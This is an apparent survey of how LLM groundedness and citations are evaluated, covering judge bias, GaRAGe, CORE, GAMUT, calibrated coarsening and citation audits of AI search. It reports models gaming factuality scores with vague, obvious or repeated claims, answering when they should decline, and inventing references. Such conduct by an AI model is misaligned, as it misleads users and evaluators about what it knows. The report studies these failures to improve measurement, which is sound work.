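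Google DeepMind (2024) said it used judges from three companies because judges tend to favor models from their own family. A bonus of 3.23 points from one judge adds about 1.1 points to a model's average when there are three judges, and would add about 1.6 with the two judges of the second version. In that version, a Gemini model and a GPT model might each get a bonus from one judge, and these would roughly cancel when the two models are compared. Claude models would get no bonus, because they no longer have a judge from their own family.

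In December 2025, the top four models on grounding all came from the same two families as the judges. This doesn't prove bias, because those models may be better at the task, and a 1.6-point bonus would explain only a small part of their lead over Claude 4.5 Opus. Using a judge from a third family would be one way to check for bias.

### Relevant passages and missing answers

FACTS Grounding supplies a document that contains what the user asked for, but a RAG system often retrieves a mixture of useful, outdated and irrelevant passages, and an answer can be grounded in the wrong ones. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages, about 15 per question. Most passages came from the web, and the rest came from collections that stand in for private files, such as employee emails from the energy company Enron and companies' financial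 filings.

Professional annotators labelled 31% of the passages as answering the question, 26% as giving related information, 27% as irrelevant, 8% as outdated and 8% as being of unknown status. They also wrote a reference answer to each question from the relevant passages. For 427 questions the passages were not good enough, so the right response was to decline to answer.

GPT-4o then judged the answers of 11 models from 2024 and earlier. It labelled each sentence, and an answer passed only if every sentence had support or needed none. Sorodoc and colleagues scored the answers once against all the passages and once against the relevant ones alone:

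| Model | Supported by any passages | Supported by relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 74.5% | 68.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51.8% | 40.0% |

The choice of passages changes the models' ranking. Gemini is well ahead of Nova Pro in the first column and slightly behind in the second. An answer based on last year's figures would get full marks on an ordinary groundedness score if last year's report was among the passages. When the researchers also required answers to address the question adequately, the highest score was Nova Pro's 60.7%.

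The second column measures only support, so it doesn't reveal which passages a model used.

The models did worse when fewer of the passages were relevant. On the stricter measure, which also requires answers to address the question, Nova Pro scored 75.3% when more than two-thirds of the passages were relevant and 43.9% when less than a third were. It also scored lower on questions whose answers change quickly (51.7%) than on questions with fixed answers (65.3%).

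On the 427 questions where they should have declined, the models usually answered anyway. GPT-4o declined most often, at 31.1%, and Mistral least often, at 5.2%. No model declined more than 3.3% of the questions answerable from the passages. Current models may do better on these measures.

Sorodoc and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o as the only judge may have favoured GPT models. Human answers would not get a perfect score on this test either. In a separate check of 300 of the human-written answers, annotators found support for 97% of 2,340 claims, leaving about 70 without it. If each of those claims were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the human answers would fail a rule requiring support for every claim.

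### What a panel of judges adds

Whether a panel reduces errors depends on how it combines the judges' verdicts. FACTS Grounding averages the judges' scores, which also averages their error rates. With the three original judges, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4.4 points. If the panel instead decided each answer by majority vote, two judges could outvote the third's mistake. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the panel would have an FNR of 3% and an FPR of 42%, and the 10-point gap would appear as 5.5 points.

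Most of that gain comes from passing more grounded answers. The FPR remains high because two of the three judges pass around half of the ungrounded answers, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since judges tend to misjudge the same answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tested panels drawn from ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small Llama 3.2 3B. They measured agreement with human ratings by Kendall's tau, which compares the order in which the judge and the people rank pairs of answers. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they disagree. On the groundedness of RAG answers, the results were:

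| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| Average with fixed weights learned from human ratings | 0.65 |
| Panel chosen separately for each answer | 0.68 |

The plain average did worse than the best single judge, probably because weak judges counted as much as strong ones. Ignoring ties, a judge with a tau of 0.63 orders about 82% of pairs the same way as the human raters, and a tau of 0.68 corresponds to 84%. Running several models on every answer is a lot of extra computation for two more pairs in a hundred, but finding the best single judge also requires human ratings, and the best judge differed from task to task.

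To choose a panel for each answer, Li and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each judge. Each model predicts how likely its judge's score is to be close to a human's, based on features such as the length, vocabulary and topic of the texts. The system picks the judges with the highest predictions and, within the panel, gives more weight to those with higher predictions.

Answer length was among the most useful features. All three judges the researchers examined in detail agreed less with people on longer answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the others on short answers but often gave top marks to long ones with unsupported content. Short answers tended to be either fully grounded or severely ungrounded, while more of the long ones were moderately ungrounded, which is harder to detect. The panels also failed more often on long answers, because even the best available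 judges were unreliable on some of them.

The method needs human ratings to learn from, and what it learns carries over only partly to new subjects. To use it on medical answers, for example, a company would probably have to pay people to rate some of them first.

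## Can an answer score well by saying less?

A groundedness score depends only on what an answer contains, so a model can raise its score by making fewer or safer claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key points for and against wind energy from a report on renewable energy full of statistics and case studies. The model replies that wind energy is "good because it's renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too". The report fully supports this reply, but the reply omits the costs, limits on location and effects on wildlife that the user presumably wanted to know about.

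### The filter in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding includes a filter meant to catch evasive answers. Each judge reads the request and the answer, but not the document, and decides whether the answer addresses the request well enough. An answer that fails counts as ungrounded, no matter how well the document supports it.

In version 1 of the benchmark, an answer failed only if all three judges rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule so that the benchmark would still mainly measure grounding. They tested the judges on 450 labelled answers, and the published error rates imply that 150 of these were inadequate. Claude caught 56 of the inadequate answers, Gemini 39 and GPT-4o 29. Because all three had to agree, the filter could have caught at most 29 (19%), and would have caught about three if their verdicts were independent.

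Averaged over all judges, the filter lowered scores by between 0.4 points for o1-preview and 2.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from first place to second. The small effect could mean that few answers were evasive, or that the filter missed most of the evasive ones. Version 2 keeps the filter with two judges, but Cheng and colleagues don't say how they combine the two verdicts.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would only pass or fail an answer, so it couldn't distinguish a summary with two of the report's six main points from one with all six if both passed.

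### Repeated and obvious claims

A model can also raise a score that counts claims by repeating a trivial truth. Suppose a biography makes four claims and two are true, so its factual precision (the share of its claims that are true) is 50%. If the model adds six sentences that all say the subject was a person, eight of the ten claims are true and precision rises to 80%.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 to write biographies in two bad styles, one that stated the obvious and one that repeated easy facts. They generated the training data from a handful of examples they had written in each style. Both models could get high scores on FActScore, the claim-by-claim measure that Min and colleagues introduced, with biographies that gave the reader almost no information.

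Their remedy, Core, is a step between splitting an answer into claims and checking them. It selects a subset of the claims, and only those count towards the score:

1. A program gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". A language model estimates the probability *P* of the claim given each of these statements, and the weight is the lowest value of −log *P*. A claim that is 90% likely to be true of any person gets a weight of 0.1 (using natural logarithms), and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6.
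2. An entailment model checks which claims follow from others. If one claim entails another, the subset can include only one of them, which removes repeats and paraphrases.
3. The program also checks that the claims follow from the sentences they came from, because splitting can introduce errors.
4. An optimiser finds the subset with the highest total weight that meets these conditions. Claims that follow from the list of obvious statements drop out.

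In the biography above, Core would remove the six empty sentences and return the score to 50%. Core also lowers the score of an answer that asserts every alternative. If a model doesn't know how a coin landed and writes that it landed both heads and tails, one of the two claims is true. But Core keeps only the combined claim, which can't be true, so the score is 0.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
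|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 gained little from repetition, probably because a model needs at least one true fact about a person to repeat. Core had a similar effect with two other claim-based scores and on texts about culture, geography and medicine.

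In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added sentences from the trained models. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core still measures only the claims an answer makes. An answer with a single informative, true claim scores 100%, so an evaluator who wants to detect omissions needs a list of what the answer should have contained.

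### Counting what is missing

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) provides such lists for 1,813 questions. The questions in its benchmark, GAMUT, are about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. For example, someone looking at a dish might ask what it is and how to make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted each list from web research, and people checked and revised it. The average list has about 15 points in three tiers: critical, valuable and background.

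A fixed list would be unfair for questions with many good answers, such as which dishes use a certain ingredient. GAMUT handles these with checks such as "names at least two of these seven dishes", and gives smaller credits for naming more. If the order of steps matters, a separate check covers it.

An LLM judge marks each point as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of each, the score for a tier is

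(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

The overall score weights the tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that says nothing scores 0. In a tier with ten points, a cautious answer that meets six and omits four scores 0.6. A bolder answer that meets eight and contradicts two scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33, because each contradiction counts twice. Adding a guess at a seventh point to the cautious answer would raise its score to 0.7 if the guess was right and lower it to 0.36 if it was wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has at least a 70% chance of being right.

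Omissions were far more common than contradictions in all 14 models:

| Model | GAMUT score | Points missing | Points contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 32.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had half the contradiction rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but left out more. A benchmark that counted only errors would measure the improvement but not the added omissions. When the researchers named the subject in the question and removed the photograph, Opus 4.8 scored 59.9%, slightly below the 62.1% for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 73.7%, so some of its omissions in the main test came from failing to recognise what was in the picture.

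Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge, but using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge gave the same ranking, with every score within two points. The lists themselves may still give Gemini an advantage by favouring the kinds of facts it tends to mention.

GAMUT can miss false claims, whereas a groundedness score can miss omissions. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the GAMUT score, even if the dish doesn't contain the ingredient. An evaluator therefore still needs to check the answer's claims separately.

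### When less detail is the better answer

A less detailed answer can be the most accurate report of what a speaker knows, though vagueness can also hide ignorance. Someone unsure of the day an album came out can truthfully give the year. In 1995, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in human judgment. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), citing them and later work, notes that people tend to start with the facts they are surest of and add less certain ones only when asked.

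Suppose we ask a model when George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* came out. Its confidence grows as its answer becomes less precise. The last column shows how much each version of the answer narrows down the days of the 1960s.

| Version | Confidence | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "On 1 November 1968" | 55% | 11.8 bits |
| "In November 1968" | 80% | 6.9 bits |
| "In 1968" | 97% | 3.3 bits |

If the model must be at least 50% confident, it can give the day. At a threshold of 75%, the most specific answer it can give is the month, and at 90% it is the year. At 99%, it can give none of the three. Without a threshold or a penalty for errors, the model should always guess the day, because that answer has the highest expected information: 6.5 bits (55% of 11.8), compared with 5.5 for the month and 3.2 for the year.

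Asking a model to be more careful may not be enough. Gong and colleagues told Mistral 7B to include only information it was 90% confident of, but 3.8% of its biographies were at least 90% correct, compared with 5.5% without the instruction. They then trained it on biographies from which they had removed the facts it was least confident of. This raised the figure to 12.6%, so most biographies still missed the target. Removing a fact also loses more than necessary. For example, removing a date because the day is doubtful also removes the year, which three other methods try to keep.

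### Conformal linguistic calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, start from the idea that a claim rules out some of the ways the world could be. A coarser claim rules out fewer, and declining to answer rules out none. Their method finds coarser claims by looking at how a model's answers vary:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times. For the album, 55 answers might give 1 November 1968, 25 might give other days that month, 17 might give other dates in 1968, and three might give other years.
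2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Starting from the most common answer, the program adds the answers closest to it in meaning. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common, because nearby answers are easier to describe together.
4. At each stage, the second model writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the others. For the album, it might write "in November 1968" when the set covers 80 answers and "in 1968" when it covers 97.

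The threshold is the number of sampled answers that a claim must cover. The researchers set it with a procedure called learn-then-test, which uses questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, a program counts how many of the resulting claims are false, then tests statistically whether the true error rate could still be above a chosen limit, ε. A threshold passes only if the test rules this out at a chosen level, α. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error rate on new questions of the same kind will be at most ε.

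This guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is right. It also depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. It limits only errors, so a claim with almost no information can satisfy it.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. They calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the rest. Accuracy on the test half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower end, so the method did not make the claims much coarser than it had to. But the underlying model did so badly on these questions that the error limits ran from 95% down to only 55%, and even the strictest allowed more than half of the answers to be wrong. The results followed the same pattern on 4,289 easier questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real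 Google searches.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the method made the small model more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2%. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o had to give full answers, while the small model got credit for coarser ones. GPT-4o also did the rewriting.

To avoid sampling 100 answers each time, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims directly for a requested level of confidence. The trained model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown. For the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it kept the full date when asked for a guess and gave only the year when asked to be "somewhat confident". When asked to be "confident", it wrote that Díaz was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to disprove but tells the reader nothing useful. The trained model followed the requested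 levels more closely than the untrained one, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover its rewrites because they don't go through the calibrated procedure.

### Selective abstraction

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to long answers. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and states its confidence in those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

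To measure how much an answer still tells the reader, the researchers count how many things each claim could be about. For a claim about a person, they use Wikidata:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of people)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Picking out one person from the full list takes 23.6 bits, and "born in London" supplies 9.2 of them, so it scores 0.39. "Born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits only one person would score 1, and "is a person" scores 0. The counts are only a rough guide, since Wikidata is incomplete and covers mostly notable people.

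In one example, a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor. An automatic checker then searched Wikipedia for support for each claim.

| Confidence threshold | Unsupported claims | Information kept | Cukor's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | 4 August 1899, St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 75% | 38% | 68% | 1890s, St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 98% | 17% | 18% | 1890s |

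Cukor was born on 7 July 1899 in New York, so the method replaced a false date with the correct decade. But at the 75% threshold, the text still gave a precise date of death in August 1993, ten years too late. The method can't correct an error the model is confident about. At 98%, the biography ends by describing Cukor as "an older adult" at the end of his life.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact questions on other subjects. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information kept and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. Making doubtful claims less specific reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact compared with deleting them. The reductions were only 7% and 8% compared with a simpler method that asked the model to revise each doubtful claim without a graded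 series. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewording claims instead of deleting them, and less from the graded series. Telling the model to match its level of detail to its confidence as it wrote did worse, with a share of unsupported claims about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact for the same amount of information kept.

Goren and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing the threshold. On a set of example prompts, a program finds the lowest threshold at which each claim comes out correct, then picks a threshold high enough for most of them. With a chosen probability, the share of wrong claims on new prompts will be no more than the target plus a small margin. In 500 trials per dataset, the results averaged close to the target, with some variation that the researchers attribute to the small number of prompts. As with conformal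 linguistic calibration, the guarantee limits errors but not how much information is lost. In a separate check, human and LLM judges generally preferred the coarser answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference depended on the model.

### Keep, coarsen or omit

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme called compositional selective specificity. Each claim has one coarser version, and a program keeps the original, uses the coarser version or leaves the claim out. The choice depends on how well the available evidence supports each version, not on the model's stated confidence. In the paper's example, the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't give the year, so the program removes only the year.

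The method has two thresholds, one for original claims and one for coarser versions. To set them, a program tries many pairs on a calibration set. It keeps a pair only if a 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unsupported claims is below 10%. For example, four unsupported claims out of 100 would pass but five would not. Among the pairs that pass, it picks the one with the highest utility:

utility = (supported originals + 0.6 × supported coarse claims − unsupported claims) / all claims in the draft

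Huang and colleagues say this is not a full statistical guarantee, because the same data are used both to test the pairs and to choose among them. If a program tries enough pairs, an unsafe one may pass by luck. Learn-then-test is designed to account for this.

The main experiment used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, which contained 11,705 claims:

| Method | Claims in the output | Supported | Utility |
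|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer unchanged | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit, default thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

The calibrated method cut the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to 150, mostly by deleting claims. The published figures imply that it left about 10,820 claims unchanged, made only about 260 coarser and removed 620. This explains why its utility is barely higher than with deletion alone. The default thresholds made about 2,100 claims coarser, many of them unnecessarily.

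The utility formula also gives every coarse claim the same credit, however vague it is. With the confidences in the *Wonderwall Music* example, the day has an expected utility of 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10, the month has 0.28, and the year has 0.55. The claim that the album came out at some point is certain to be true, so it gets 0.60, the highest score of the four. A measure like Goren and colleagues' would avoid this by giving such a claim almost no credit. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that a weak system could appear trustworthy by being vague, and they recommend reporting how much detail remains along with how much of it is supported.

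### Which numbers to report together

Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in chatbots before these methods appeared. Their 2024 paper, *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, studied replies that had to fit the conversation (specificity) and keep to a source (attribution). Either score is easy to maximise alone. A chatbot that copies out the source gets the highest attribution score, and one that ignores the source can write the most natural reply. When the researchers hid parts of the conversation from a model, its attribution score rose and its specificity score fell. Hiding parts of the source had the opposite effect.

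The same paper's system, PLEDGE, plans a reply before writing it, and an added step edits the plan to improve both scores. For plans made of keywords, the edits raised the combined automatic score from 0.455 to 0.479, but the combined human rating fell slightly, from 0.822 to 0.811. The edited replies tended to be shorter and blander, and the automatic specificity score favoured bland replies because it was higher for predictable text. Human-written replies got only 0.231 on the combined automatic score. Reporting two scores is therefore useful only if vagueness lowers at least one of them.

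In two other tests in the FACTS suite, the model that scores higher on one measure scores lower on another. One test asks factual questions to be answered without documents or web search. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 43.2%, because GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and GPT-5.1 declined only 11.3%. On the questions they attempted, their accuracy was about equal, at 49.6% for GPT-5 mini and 48.7% for GPT-5.1. The other test asks questions about images. GPT-5.1 avoided contradictions in 65.0% of its answers, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it covered the essential facts in 58.3%, compared with 67.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

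The right pair of numbers depends on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Measure of reliability | Measure that vagueness would lower |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | Accuracy on attempted questions | Share of all questions answered correctly |
| Short answer that may be coarse | Share of answers that are true | Average level of detail of the true answers, as in GRANOLA-EQ |
| Long answer | Share of distinct, informative claims with support, as with Core | Share of the needed facts that the answer covers, as in GAMUT |
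| Long answer after coarsening | Share of claims with support | Information in the supported claims, compared with the original answer |

Goren and colleagues count the information in all of an answer's claims, true or false, so the original Cukor biography scores 100% even though 70% of its claims lack support. Counting only supported claims would fix this, but any comparison with a model's own first draft still favours a model whose draft was vague. The answer about wind energy would keep 100% of its information, all of it supported, because there was nothing to remove. An evaluator can detect this vagueness only by comparing the answer with what the question required or what the source contained.

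## Do the citations in AI answers support the claims they follow?

Many chatbots and search engines now attach links to their answers, but readers rarely check the answers against the linked sources. A citation can fail in several ways, and each needs its own check. Suppose an answer says that George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968 and cites a source for that date.

| Check | A citation that would fail |
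|---|---|
| Does the cited item exist? | A biography that nobody wrote |
| Does the link open? | A fan page that has gone offline |
| Is the page relevant? | A page about the Oasis song "Wonderwall" |
| Does it support the exact claim? | A page about the album that gives only the year |
| Is it a good source? | An anonymous forum post that gives the month |

A simple program can check whether a cited link opens, but checking whether the source supports the claim requires comparing the meaning of two texts. Most audits rely on an LLM judge or an entailment classifier to do this, so the judge's or classifier's mistakes affect their results.

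### Precision and recall for a four-sentence answer

Suppose a model cites four pages about Harrison. A biography gives his birth date and his role in the Beatles, and a history of the band also gives his role. A discography gives the album's release date and describes it as a film soundtrack. A shop listing gives only the title and price.

| Sentence | Citations | Supported by its citations together? | Citations that count |
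|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. | Biography, band history | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| He was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | Biography, discography | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The album was a film soundtrack. | Discography, shop listing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It reached the US album chart. | Shop listing | No | 0 of 1 |

Under the formulas in *Wyvern* (2026), citation recall is 3/4, or 0.75, because three of the four sentences have full support. Citation precision is 5/7, or about 0.71, because five of the seven citations count. A citation counts only if the sentence's citations together support the sentence. It must also either support the sentence alone or be one that the others aren't enough without. The claim about Harrison's age needs both the biography and the discography, so both count. The shop listing doesn't count because it adds nothing to the discography.

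Other rules give different results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) counts only necessary citations. Neither citation for the first sentence would then count, because each makes the other redundant, and precision would fall to 3/7. An evaluator who checks one page at a time would reject both citations for Harrison's age, also lowering precision to 3/7 and recall to 2/4. Dropping the citation from the last sentence would raise precision to 5/6 without changing recall, so scoring by precision alone rewards leaving claims uncited.

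Both measures date from 2023, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026). Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used them to test four generative search engines, which write answers from search results. They found that the citations fully supported 51.5% of statements, a figure quoted in *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that automatically checks whether the cited passages entail the claim.

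### Does the cited item exist?

Language models can invent references that look real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 55.4% of responses named a paper that doesn't exist, with rates for individual models ranging from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses got every bibliographic detail right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, but it answered only about half the time, so its rate among the references it gave would be about twice as high.

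In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, without letting it search. They could verify more of the references when it used high reasoning effort than when it used low effort.

Web search reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. Across the systems tested in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented, and 5% to 18% did not open. Deep research agents, which run many searches before writing a long report, had the highest rates of invented addresses. When the researchers gave models a tool for checking links, the share that did not open fell below 1%, though the benefit depended on how well the model used the tool.

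A source can be real and good even if its link is dead. Seo, Jeong and colleagues describe an answer that cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report, at an address the government had shut down months earlier. The report was an excellent source for the question, but the reader couldn't open it.

### An incomplete database can make real citations look invented

A program can check for invented citations by looking each one up in a database, but the result depends on what the database contains. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) showed how large this effect can be by checking the same answers against two versions of one database.

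Four models each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program extracted the articles of law cited in the answers and looked each one up in a database built from court decisions. An early version of the database had about 467,000 records of a court citing a law, and a version built from the same national registry ten weeks later had 331 million.

| Model | Apparently invented, small database | Apparently invented, large database |
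|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

These figures are averages over answers. The small database lacked 386 of the 1,654 citations in all the answers, and the large one lacked four. Most of the missing articles were real, but no court decision in the small database cited them.

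A simple model of sampling explains the pattern. If a database holds a random share *p* of all records, and *k* records mention an article, the chance that the article appears at all is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The small database had roughly 0.15% as many records as the large one. An article with 1,000 records in the large database therefore has a 78% chance of appearing in the small one, but an article with ten records has a 1.5% chance. As a result, a model that cites obscure but real laws looks less honest than one that cites famous laws. When Ovcharov sampled the large database down to the size of the small one, the formula for these chances reproduced the original scores to within about 0.02 on average.

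A separate register of legislation showed that the large database was more accurate than the small one. In an earlier check of a fifth system, the small database lacked 54 different articles, all of them real. Of the four that the large database lacked, two were certainly invented, because their numbers were higher than that of the last article in the code. One was real, and one may have been repealed.

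With the large database, the models' results also barely differed. None of the differences was statistically significant with 100 questions per model, whichever database Ovcharov used. More questions might reveal small differences, but the check would still show only that an article exists, not that it supports the answer's claim.

Checks on academic references face the same difficulty. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study that allows for gaps in the databases by comparing the share of unmatched references with the share from before language models were in use, and counting only the increase as a sign of invention. This method can estimate a rate over many papers, but it can't show whether a particular reference is invented, which matters when the result has consequences for an author. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference ICLR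 used an automated checker in 2026 and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, but that the checker also raised a significant number of false alarms.

### Working links, unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program then fetched the cited pages and tested whether each link opened. An LLM judge decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence that cited it, and whether it supported that sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

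| Model | Links that opened | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, over 94% of links worked, but the cited sources supported the claims 24% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. So a reader who opened a few links to see whether they looked right would be misled. The paper calls its last measure factual accuracy, though it is closer to groundedness.

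The scores are probably lower than a more lenient audit would give, for two reasons. The judge compares a sentence with one cited page at a time, so the sentence about Harrison's age would fail twice. When several uncited sentences come before a cited one, the program also assigns the citation to all of them, even if it was meant only for the cited sentence.

In a second experiment, the researchers limited how many times two of the models could use their search tools. Support fell as the limit rose:

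| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from 2 calls to 150 was 42 percentage points, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models get worse at matching facts to the pages they came from as the amount of material grows. The scoring may also contribute to the fall, because a model that has read more pages may write more sentences that combine information from several of them.

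*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that combining sources is difficult. The study covered three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another, and checked each agent's output against its own input. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that copied snippets from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of the sampled cases. In summaries that covered all the results of a search, 62.0% of sentences had mistakes.

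Many of these mistakes were in the citation rather than the claim. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were sentences that its notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a needed source. Both lower citation recall, but a missing citation is easier to fix than an invented fact. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it original snippets instead of summarised notes raised recall by about five percentage points.

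### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews, the answers that appear above ordinary search results. Two audits from 2026 give very different figures for how often the cited pages support these answers.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and extracted 98,020 claims from the resulting overviews. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, including 4.1% that conflicted with the cited pages and 7.0% that were not addressed in the text the researchers could retrieve.

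Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

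The 56.7% estimate is corrected for the classifier's mistakes. People also checked 100 statements, and the classifier's labels matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support that the classifier had missed, so its uncorrected figure was too low.

The difference between the audits may come partly from the questions. Agnoli and colleagues used questions written to resemble real health conversations, with a median length of 31 words, and many need advice that fits a particular situation. The audits also split and checked the answers differently, and neither applied its method to the other's answers. Citations can also change between runs. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) summarises a study that found reduced consistency when researchers repeated the same queries, so one run per question may not be typical.

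Answers to risky questions were more likely to have no citations. Agnoli and colleagues found none in 17.6% of the overviews for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, and none in 6.4% of those for low-risk questions.

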